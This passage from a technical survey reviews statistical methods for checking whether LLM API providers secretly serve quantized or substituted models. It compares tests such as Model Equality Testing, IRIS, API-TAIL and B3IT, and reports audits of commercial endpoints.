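Most services return text instead of token numbers, so the verifier has to compare characters. A 50-token answer can be about 1,000 characters long, so the test loses statistical power. Gao and colleagues found that collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten could compensate, and estimated that the audit would still cost less than $5.

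### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt several times, which a dishonest provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests only one answer per prompt from the service and samples repeatedly from the trusted copy instead.

The test uses 100 prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, the verifier collects one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model, each up to 30 tokens long. The reference model is then used to score all 101 answers. At each position, the vocabulary is ranked from most to least probable, and the chosen token's rank is recorded. The answer's score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks, so answers with less expected tokens score higher. For example, an answer whose three tokens ranked first, first and fourth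 would score (0 + 0 + ln 4) / 3 = 0.46.

The verifier then finds where the service's answer falls among the reference's 100. If the answer scores higher than 70 of them and ties with none, its percentile is 0.70. A random number settles ties. If the service runs the correct model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere. Over many prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a quantized model, more of them should land near 1, because quantization tends to produce tokens to which the reference assigns lower probability.

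The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the percentiles are. The verifier sorts the n percentiles and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²,

where rᵢ is the i-th smallest percentile and (2i − 1)/(2n) is its position in a perfectly even spread. With four prompts, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the service's percentiles are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then ω² is about 0.30, compared with 0.02 for a perfectly even spread. Even this lopsided result isn't significant at the 5% level, which is why the test needs far more than four prompts.

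Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated services that used a quantized model for some of their answers. They varied the share of quantized answers from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. A test that flagged 5% of services at random would have an average power of 0.05.

| Quantized model | Rank test, chat prompts | MMD, chat prompts | Rank test, coding prompts | Rank test, maths prompts |
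|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, the rank test did no better than chance. It could detect 4-bit weights, but only when they produced a large share of the answers. Its power averaged 0.64 across different shares, which would put the detection threshold at 36% if power jumped from zero to one at a single share. But power rises gradually, so the test would sometimes detect smaller shares and miss larger ones.

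The rank test beat MMD on most 4-bit models, but both methods had the same small budget. For MMD, this was ten answers to each of ten prompts, or at most 3,000 tokens, less than a quarter of what Gao and colleagues used. The results favour the rank test for small audits but don't show which method is better for large ones.

Changing the hardware caused extra false alarms in both tests. When Zhu and colleagues moved an unmodified model from one type of GPU to another, the rank test flagged 6 to 9% of samples and MMD flagged 8 to 14%, although the intended rate was 5%. MMD was also sensitive to formatting differences. One service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and MMD flagged the service every time. After the team restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

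### Where simpler text checks fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their FP8 and INT8 versions, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing (50%). Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

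Asking a model to identify itself worked no better. Models often named their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision. A provider can also instruct the model to claim another identity.

Benchmark scores usually changed too little to be useful. The FP8 version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 78.2% for the original. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fell further on a mathematics benchmark, from 20.4% to 15.2%. However, the quantized model's four runs had a reported standard deviation of exactly zero at a temperature of 0.5, so they may not have been independent. Providers can also recognise published benchmark questions and send them to the correct model.

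Comparing temperature-0 answers word for word failed for a different reason. No service's answer exactly matched the team's local answer on any of the 100 prompts, as the earlier evidence on honest noise would suggest.

Cai and colleagues then tested MMD on services that mixed original and INT8 answers. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the INT8 version. On larger models, its power was higher in that case, but fell to about 5%, the false positive rate, when only a fifth of the answers came from the INT8 version.

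The drop follows from the formula for MMD. In the earlier example, a service that used the altered model for one answer in five would return "cat" 56% of the time, rather than the 80% expected if it always used that model. The MMD would fall from 0.18 to 0.0072, a factor of 25. When the MMD is close to zero, its random error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so an audit that needed 250 answers would now need about 25 times as many, or more than 6,000.

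### Looking for individual telltale answers

Mixed traffic is easier to detect if the substitute model sometimes gives an answer that the correct model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) call such answers "tells" in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* and based an auditing method, IRIS, on them.

In IRIS, the verifier asks a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at randomness, and each is biased in its own way. The verifier collects labelled answers from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. The classifier scores how untypical an answer is of the correct model, and an answer counts as a tell if its score exceeds a threshold that the correct model's answers rarely exceed.

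If a substitute handles a share ε of requests and gives a tell with probability q, a share εq of all answers will contain a tell. By the earlier rule for spot checks, about 3/(εq) queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 10% of traffic replaced and a tell rate of 40%, that is 75 queries. Halving the replaced share doubles the number of queries needed, but would quadruple it for MMD.

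This advantage depends on the correct model almost never producing a tell. If a single tell is enough to flag a service, and the verifier wants a false positive rate of 5% over 75 queries, no more than about one in 1,500 of the correct model's answers can be a tell. The verifier needs thousands of reference answers to establish such a low rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of queries again grows with the square of 1/ε if the two models' answers overlap so much that no suitable threshold exists.

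The team simulated mixed services using real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 queries and 30% of the traffic replaced, IRIS flagged the service 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because their answers were too similar, often because the models were closely related. A model and its quantized version are usually more alike than any of these pairs, so the 85% does not measure how well IRIS detects quantization.

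In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a simple text classifier could detect quantization in the answers that Gao and colleagues had published. On Llama 3 70B, it separated 4-bit and 8-bit answers from 16-bit ones with AUCs of 1.00 and 0.99. On Llama 3 8B, the AUCs were 0.53 and 0.45, about what guessing would give. Model Equality Testing usually detected both changes to the smaller model, so the answers did contain evidence of quantization, but only when pooled. The classifier's AUCs are also rough, since comparing 16-bit with 32-bit answers from the larger model gave 0.37 when the expected value was about 0.5.

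### Prompts that leave the model a choice

The amount a verifier learns from an answer depends on how predictable it is. Entropy measures this in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, an even choice among 100 numbers has 6.64, and an answer that never varies has none. Low-entropy prompts produce few near-ties, so a quantized model usually responds to them just as the original would.

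Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of entropy on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When they asked for a single coin flip, 48 queries weren't enough to distinguish the models with an AUC of 0.95. With the best prompts, which asked for a string of flips or digits, one query was enough. The evidence was strongest near a temperature of 1 and disappeared at 0, where repeating a query returns the same answer. These tests compared different models, so they show why high-entropy prompts help but not how many queries it would take to detect a change in precision.

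The rank test's results may partly reflect the same effect. Its score for 4-bit Gemma was 0.39 on chat prompts but only 0.14 on coding prompts, which often have few sensible continuations. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

High-entropy answers can be very short. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". He used ten tasks in four languages and usually repeated each of the 40 combinations 30 times. The answers were far less random than requested. In the median case, the most common answer appeared 71% of the time and the entropy was 1 bit.

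Bruckner compared the answer frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model's answers are 70% "42" and 30% "37", and another's are 50% each, the divergence is about 0.03.

To estimate error rates, he split each model's answers in half. Comparisons between halves from the same model represented honest services, and comparisons between different models represented substitutions. With all 40 combinations, the test could be set to raise false alarms and miss substitutions at the same rate, 7.3%. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, that rate was 10.6%. Collecting all the data cost $34.44. Judging by the totals, an answer took 3.6 output tokens on average instead of one, so 120 queries would use about 430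 output tokens.

The study doesn't measure how well the method detects quantization, because every substitute was a different model. Real audits may also produce more false positives than the study found, because the two halves of each model's answers came from alternating queries over the same period and so don't reflect differences between days.

Bruckner's method needs only a trusted source of answers, which can be the developer's own service, so it works for models with secret weights. IRIS and Model Equality Testing also work without the weights, while the rank test needs them to rank tokens. But a provider can recognise requests for random numbers more easily than the ordinary conversations used in the rank test. Bruckner suggests rephrasing the questions for each audit, so that the provider can't just look for questions from a published list.

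### Allowing for differences between honest providers

Honest providers may use different default temperatures, add their own system prompts or apply a repetition penalty (which makes a model less likely to reuse words). A test that compares the text with one fixed configuration can mistake any of these for a substitute model. *API-TAIL* instead uses a composite null hypothesis, which treats the provider as honest if at least one configuration on a list of acceptable ones could have produced its answers.

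The method runs each answer through the reference and calculates every token's cross-entropy, here called its surprisal. It then subtracts the surprisal that the reference would expect on average at that position, adds up the differences and divides by their expected spread:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²),

where sₜ is the token's surprisal, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its expected variance. A typical answer has a z near 0. If the scores followed a normal curve, about one in 740 would exceed 3.

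The batch-wide temperature correction uses the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. An answer counts as unusual if it still scores above 3 after the correction. To set a threshold for the number of unusual answers, the team generated answers with the correct model under 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the experiment. They simulated many honest audits for each configuration, found the 95th percentile of the number of unusual answers, and used the largest of these percentiles as the threshold. The thresholds allowed five to eight unusual answers out of 200, whereas normally distributed scores would produce about 0.3 on average.

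The team needed this tolerance because the false alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27% in one experiment when they removed the repetition and similar penalties from the list. After they recalibrated the rank test and MMD to accept the full list, neither could detect a service that sent 10% of its traffic to another model, even with 200 requests. *API-TAIL* detected this substitution in most cases. But when the substitute was the model's previous release, served from the developer's platform, it flagged at most 7% of audits that used long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic replaced.

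Newer work has also focused on substituted models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 16 models from ten families to measure how well reference fingerprints reveal a full replacement and how accurately they estimate the share of mixed traffic.

### How the tests compare

| Test | What the verifier needs | Queries | Output tokens | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
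| Model Equality Testing | answers from a reference | 250 | up to 12,500 | 4-bit weights in most models, 8-bit in some | 4–7% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | the model's weights | 100 | up to 3,000 | 4-bit weights that produce much of the text | 6–9% on a different GPU |
| IRIS | answers from a trusted endpoint and possible substitutes | 80 | one short string per query | another model handling 30% of traffic | 1.7% |
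| Single-token distributions | answers from a trusted endpoint | about 120 | about 430 | another model handling all traffic | 10.6% |
| API-TAIL | the model's weights | 200 | up to 6,000 for short answers or 80,000 for long ones | another model handling 10% of traffic | at most 6.9% |

The tests that need the least data look efficient partly because they were tried on changes that are easier to detect. Only the results for Model Equality Testing and the rank test come from comparing a model with its own quantized version. By comparison, Token-DiFR needed about 1,000 tokens to reliably detect 4-bit weights in the hardest model it was tested on, at a false positive rate of 1%.

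### Why a tolerant test also accepts quantization

*API-TAIL* treats common forms of quantization as legitimate. Its list of acceptable configurations includes FP8 and INT4 weights, and the endpoints it counts as honest include several that advertise FP8. It sets the threshold so that the test would flag no more than about 5% of audits for any configuration on the list. An undisclosed switch to one of these formats should therefore pass the test.

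The list doesn't include FP4, another 4-bit format, but services using it usually passed too. With short answers, the test flagged at most 1.3% of their audits. With long answers, it flagged no audits of FP4 services for Qwen3.8-27B and between 2% and 53% for Gemma 4. Most of those Gemma services also ignored the requested temperature, and one added its own system prompt, so precision may not have caused the higher rates. The test flagged 13.5% of audits of the only Gemma service without such complications.

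Removing quantized configurations from the list might not make the test sensitive to them. Karvonen and colleagues showed with their attack on cross-entropy that changing the temperature can offset quantization's effect on the average. The test's temperature adjustment probably does much the same, leaving only the few answers unusual enough to score above 3.

A second problem is that the threshold has to accommodate the most unusual configuration on the list. Suppose an honest service produces at most one unusual answer in 200 with standard settings and up to seven with a strong repetition penalty, while a 4-bit service produces four. The 4-bit service would fail a test that accepted only the standard settings, but it would pass one that also accepted the penalty. Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit references. Their test had less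 power because a service failed only if it differed significantly from both.

To detect quantization from text, a verifier therefore has to eliminate other differences by matching the provider's chat template, temperature and penalties, and then test against a single precision. If the provider doesn't disclose those settings, the verifier may be able to show that the service's text differs from the reference's, but not that quantization is the reason.

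## Controlled experiments: watching one endpoint for changes over time

When a model's weights are secret, an outside verifier can record how an endpoint answers today, send the same requests next week and test whether the answers have changed. This also helps with open-weight models when the provider won't disclose its settings, because an unusual system prompt or temperature affects both recordings alike. A monitor has to be cheap because it may run every hour for years, so two of the three methods described here read only one output token per request.

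### Tracking log-probabilities

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an endpoint the letter "x" and request one output token, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values are computed from the model's logits, so random sampling doesn't affect them. They still vary between requests because of noise that occurs even when the endpoint hasn't changed. For GPT-4.1, they fluctuated around steady averages over two weeks.

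The verifier collects ten responses as a baseline and ten more later. It averages each candidate's log-probability within each set and calculates

S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are candidate i's two averages and m is the number of candidates that appeared in either set. If a response leaves out a candidate because it ranked too low, the verifier fills in the lowest log-probability in that response.

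Suppose three candidates had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the baseline, and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.06 a week later. Then S is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.07. The verifier uses a permutation test to check whether noise could explain this difference. The verifier pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give an S of 0.07 or more, the p-value is 0.01. The test does not assume a particular distribution for the noise.

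### TinyChange and the thousandfold saving

To measure how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It turns one model into 58 altered versions, ranging from almost identical to ruined, in three ways:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on 1 to 512 conversations, one per step. Some versions update all the weights, and others use LoRA, which trains a small add-on.
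- Pruning removes between one weight in 1,024 and all of them.
- Noise adds a random number to every weight, with a standard deviation between 0.00003 and 1.

The team altered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to produce 290 versions. They mixed the test prompts with other conversations to reproduce the noise of a busy server. They then compared log-probability tracking with two methods that use only text.

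| Method | AUC across all versions | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 20,000 | $146 |

The claim that the method is 1,000 times cheaper than Model Equality Testing is based on annual costs of $0.14 and $146. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, these amounts pay for one response per prompt per hour, so the monitor takes ten hours to collect ten responses to each prompt. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, compared with about $1,460 for Model Equality Testing, so the ratio would stay the same. The method's advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain than the saving, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlap widely.

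Log-probability tracking did better on very small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning had removed only one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions reached it only when one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for every method to detect, since its updates are much smaller. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

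TinyChange includes no quantized models, but its noise levels can be roughly compared with the rounding errors that quantization causes. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.07. A 4-bit format then has steps of 0.01, and rounding to the nearest step causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.003, roughly 100 times the weakest noise in the benchmark. The errors of an 8-bit format would be about five times the weakest noise. Rounding errors don't behave exactly like random noise, so this comparison can't replace a test on quantized weights.

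The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded to Chauvin and colleagues returned. Providers can also refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting output limits below 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which could make each check up to twelve times as expensive.

### Border inputs

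Most endpoints return only the chosen token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), that makes this token almost as informative as log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

With two candidates, the chance that the sampler picks the first is

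P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where g is the first token's lead over the second and T is the temperature. The table shows what happens when a small change to the model raises the first token's logit by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tied tokens: P before → after | First token leads by 1: P before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
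| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, a verifier would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect either shift reliably. At 0.001, the answers to the tied prompt change from an even split to almost always the same token, so a handful of answers is enough.

Fisher information expresses this more generally. It measures how much one sample reveals about a small change in some quantity, here the lead g. To calculate it, one squares the rate at which P changes with g and divides by the variance of a single draw. The rate is P(1 − P)/T and the variance is P(1 − P), so

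I = P(1 − P) / T².

The number of samples a verifier needs is inversely proportional to I. For a tie, I equals 1/(4T²), which is 0.25 at temperature 1 and 2,500 at 0.01. The verifier therefore needs about 10,000 times fewer samples at the lower temperature, as long as the shift is small compared with T. When one token leads by 1, lowering the temperature instead reduces the information, from 0.20 at temperature 1 to 0.0045 at 0.1 and practically nothing at 0.01, because P(1 − P) shrinks much faster than T². Chauvin and colleagues prove that, with a full vocabulary and almost any small change to the weights, the information also grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0 if tokens tie, and vanishes if one token leads.

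Exact ties would almost never occur if logits had unlimited precision, but between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two nearby logits often round to the same number. Numerical noise can then change which token is chosen, even at temperature 0 and when the provider has changed nothing. A provider with fully repeatable kernels might return the same token every time, and the verifier would have to look for border inputs at a slightly higher temperature.

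### Finding border inputs and checking them

The verifier finds border inputs by sending short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three attempts produce both 75% of the time. At that rate, if one prompt in a hundred is a border input, finding one takes about 400 requests on average. Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. They tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. The set-up cost averaged less than half a cent on the endpoints they then monitored.

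They then recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Every later check sends each input three times, for a total of 15 requests, and compares the new token frequencies with the recorded ones. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies. If an input used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces one of them, the distance is 0.5.

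Three answers from an unchanged endpoint also agree a quarter of the time, so the verifier averages over five prompts. If all five are even ties, the average reaches 0.5 by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. With hourly checks, that would still cause about nine false alarms a year.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and some even smaller changes. B3IT reached an average AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. At the same price, a version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature 0 scored 0.61. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, which is the basis for the claimed 30-fold saving. The $2.20 covers all 15 requests every hour, so it should be compared with $1.40 for log-probability tracking, not $0.14.

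For a single fine-tuning step, the AUC was 0.87. This means an unchanged endpoint would look more suspicious than the altered one about one time in eight, so a monitor would need several checks to be confident that an endpoint had changed. Neither the B3IT paper nor the one on log-probability tracking reports what share of changes its method catches when false alarms are limited to 1% of unchanged endpoints. For a monitor that runs thousands of checks a year, that figure matters more than the AUC. The extended benchmark also leaves out quantization. In theory, quantization should break ties because it changes nearly every weight, but these experiments don't show how reliably B3IT would detect it.

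Border inputs are specific to a model. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another endpoint with the same model, but only 1.07 times on an endpoint with a different model. If the model changes, many of the ties break and the monitor raises an alarm. Prompts whose ties have broken are little help in detecting the next change, so the verifier has to search for new ones.

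### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Its system, Stability Monitor, a joint project of Project VAIL and the University of Illinois, sends 800 requests, each answered in a few tokens. It converts every answer into a vector, with similar texts lying close together. The collected vectors are the endpoint's fingerprint, which, unlike an activation fingerprint, describes only the text.

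For each prompt, the system compares two fingerprints using the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between an old answer and a new one) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers).

The energy distance is close to the MMD in Model Equality Testing, but uses distances instead of similarities. If "cat" and "dog" are one unit apart, and the share of "cat" answers rises from 50% to 80%, the energy distance is 2 × 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18, the same as the MMD for that example. The system adds up the energy distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

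If a monitor raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.05, about one in 20 fingerprints would trigger a false alarm when nothing had changed. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence with e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.05 into 2.2 and one of 0.5 into 0.7. If the comparisons were independent, a monitor could multiply the e-values and raise an alarm when the product reached 20. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm would then be at most 5%, however long it ran. Four p-values of 0.05 in a row would trigger an alarm, since the product of their e-values is 25.

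Leshin and colleagues don't give their conversion or their threshold. Their comparisons also aren't independent, because the system compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline until an alarm, when the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline. If a baseline is unusual by chance, all the fingerprints compared with it will look somewhat different from it, and the 5% guarantee for multiplied e-values may not hold.

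The team tested the system on models they hosted themselves. They took a fingerprint every hour, made one change without notifying the monitor, and waited for an alarm.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision | Qwen2.5-14B from BF16 to INT8 | 1 |
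| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The INT8 result is the only direct evidence from these three methods that a verifier can detect quantization by comparing an endpoint with its own past. Detecting INT8 took 800 requests, while detecting the temperature change took 14,400. Leshin and colleagues say that the endpoints looked stable before each change and again after the alarm, but they don't report a false alarm rate or how often they repeated each test. The INT8 result comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and may not carry over to others, since Model Equality Testing's power to detect 8-bit weights varied widely between models.

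### Endpoints with many kinds of server

In these experiments, the endpoint stayed the same until the researchers changed it, but a large commercial service may send consecutive requests to servers with different hardware or software. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) looked for signs of this in the label OpenAI attached to each response to identify the server configuration. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 labels for six model names, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name had between 37 and 223 different labels, and its most common label accounted for only 7 to 19% of responses. Even dated model versions, which OpenAI describes as fixed, had dozens of labels. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the label covers, so some of these configurations may behave identically.

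When an endpoint runs on more than one type of server, a change in the share of requests each type handles can cause a false alarm. Suppose a candidate's log-probability is −1.00 on one type of server and −1.10 on another. If the first type handles 80% of requests on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, the average moves from −1.02 to −1.08, although neither type of server has changed. A baseline collected over several days would include more of this normal variation.

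Chauvin and colleagues used much stricter rules when they monitored commercial endpoints. For log-probability tracking, they compared successive sets of 24 hourly responses and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. For B3IT, the average distance had to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four days. These rules prevent constant alarms from noisy endpoints, but they probably miss changes as small as a single fine-tuning step.

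Mixed fleets can also hide faults. If one server in ten starts running a quantized model, ten requests will all miss it 35% of the time. If that server was already quantized when the verifier recorded the baseline, the verifier won't see a change. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which compares endpoints with a trusted reference, reports the most extreme runs separately because an occasional bad server may barely affect the average.

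### What an alarm means

An endpoint that has run a 4-bit model since its first day will look stable. If the provider later replaces it with the advertised BF16 model, Stability Monitor will raise an alarm, just as it would for the opposite switch. The monitor then treats the new state as normal, whether better or worse. A developer can partly solve this by recording the baseline from a deployment it has already checked, but an outside customer has to trust that the first state was correct.

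The alarm also doesn't identify the cause, so it isn't evidence of quantization. Stability Monitor detected a switch from vLLM to Transformers, both legitimate ways to run a model, just as quickly as it detected INT8 weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* reports that overriding the requested settings can make an endpoint fail a consistency test even though the model is the same. Chauvin and colleagues reasonably reply that customers should still be told about any systematic change, since it can affect their software or make research hard to reproduce.

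A larger deviation also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Wu and colleagues measured how far seven hosted DeepSeek services deviated from a trusted reference and found little association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests long tasks carried out through a computer's command line, services with extreme deviations in some runs completed fewer tasks as the tasks required more model output. Seven services are too few to establish either pattern firmly. To find out whether quality fell, a verifier therefore has to test the endpoint on the work it is meant to do, and ideally compare the results with those from before the change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking to decide when such a test is worth running.

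## What audits of deployed services have found

Researchers have tried most of these tests on commercial endpoints. There, unlike in a controlled experiment, they can see only that the output differs from a reference or from earlier output, and they usually can't confirm why. The audits below used different tests on different models, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of faulty endpoints.

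| Test | When | Endpoints | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Summer 2024 | 31 for Llama 3 and 3.1, from nine companies | 10 answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts per test | 11 flagged |
| Token-DiFR | November 2025 | 5 for Llama 3.1 8B | about 500,000 greedy tokens per endpoint | 1 near BF16, 1 near FP8, 3 further away |
| Log-probability tracking | 2025, over four months | 189, from ten companies | 1.7 million one-token responses | 37 suspected changes |
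| B3IT | 23 days around January 2026 | 53 | up to 15 one-token answers a day per endpoint | 8 lasting changes |
| API-TAIL | 2026 | 26 that its developers considered honest | 200 answers per audit | false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits |

### Llama endpoints in 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues accepted an endpoint if its text was consistent with either 16-bit or 32-bit weights. All four Perplexity endpoints failed, along with three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. These failures are unlikely to be due to chance, because the team ran about 60 combinations of endpoint and prompt set at a false positive rate of 1% and failed an endpoint only if the test rejected it in at least half of ten repetitions. The results describe the services as they were in summer 2024, and one of the nine companies, Anyscale, retired its endpoints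 that August.

Some deviations were large, with Perplexity's Llama 3 8B about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated OpenAI model, was. In one published example, three continuations from Perplexity all gave the same publisher and year for a book, while those from the reference varied. Gao and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's answers were less random than the original model's. Quantization might contribute, but a lower temperature or a stricter top-p setting is a simpler explanation, even though the team had requested a temperature of 1.

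Only two of the companies disclosed optimizations that could alter the output. Fireworks said it reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together said it used quantization. Together nevertheless passed every test. The team had to compare characters instead of tokens, which lowers the test's power, so a pass is weak evidence of full precision. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together, and says that no provider saw the results before publication. Cai and colleagues later measured large distances between instances of the same model even when they audited Together, and concluded that differences in serving software can produce false results.

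Karvonen and colleagues used a more sensitive test on five services in November 2025. They first ran 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 through their own copies of Llama 3.1 8B to get a typical score for each of four formats: BF16, FP8 weights, an FP8 KV cache and 4-bit weights. They then sent the same prompts to the providers. Groq's score fell between those for BF16 and the FP8 KV cache, which is consistent with the near-BF16 service it advertised. Silicon Flow advertised FP8, and its score was close to the one for FP8 weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

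Karvonen and colleagues inspected the outliers and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, so their models received different text from the reference on every request. They think this explains much of the divergence, but they did not rerun the reference with the older template, so the audit doesn't establish the precision of either service. They offer no explanation for Hyperbolic. Scores that agree with the advertised format are also limited evidence. Each score is a single average, so a BF16 service with some other small difference could score close to the FP8 reference.

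In the two Llama audits, Groq's Llama 3.1 8B endpoint failed on coding prompts in 2024 but came close to the reference in 2025, while DeepInfra's passed in 2024 and diverged in 2025. Either company may have changed its service, but the tests also differed in prompts, sampling and sensitivity.

### What 37 newer endpoints advertised

Quantization is now common among services that disclose their precision. The endpoint list in *API-TAIL* covers 37 OpenRouter endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Fifteen advertised FP8 weights, eight advertised FP4, four advertised a 16-bit format, and ten stated no precision. A customer who assumes that an open-weight model runs in BF16 unless the provider says otherwise would often be guessing.

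The test's developers classed 26 of these endpoints as honest. These endpoints advertised at least 8-bit precision or did not state a precision, documented no system prompt of their own, and responded to the requested temperature. The team simulated 4,000 audits of each endpoint using its real answers. The highest false alarm rate, 6.9%, came from a Gemma endpoint that advertised FP8. Because the classification relied on the providers' own descriptions and a short probe, the team could not rule out hidden substitution among the 26, and the study would have counted any substitution the test missed as a correct pass.

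The test reacted most strongly to a Qwen endpoint whose provider documented that it added its own system prompt. It flagged this endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. The FP4 endpoints for the same model almost always passed. Six of the 36 endpoints that completed the probe also appeared to ignore the requested temperature, which is another cause of mismatches unrelated to the weights.

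### Changes over weeks and months

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities and found 37 changes, which affected 29 endpoints. They monitored all the endpoints in the study for a combined 42.8 years, so the average endpoint changed about once every 14 months. The rates varied widely between companies. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, and OpenAI had none in 6.9.

Companies that host other developers' models seem to change them more often than companies that host their own. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, had one change between them in 9.7 endpoint-years, while the other eight companies had 36 in 33.1. The strict rule for counting changes may exaggerate this gap, because a change at a noisy endpoint could go uncounted.

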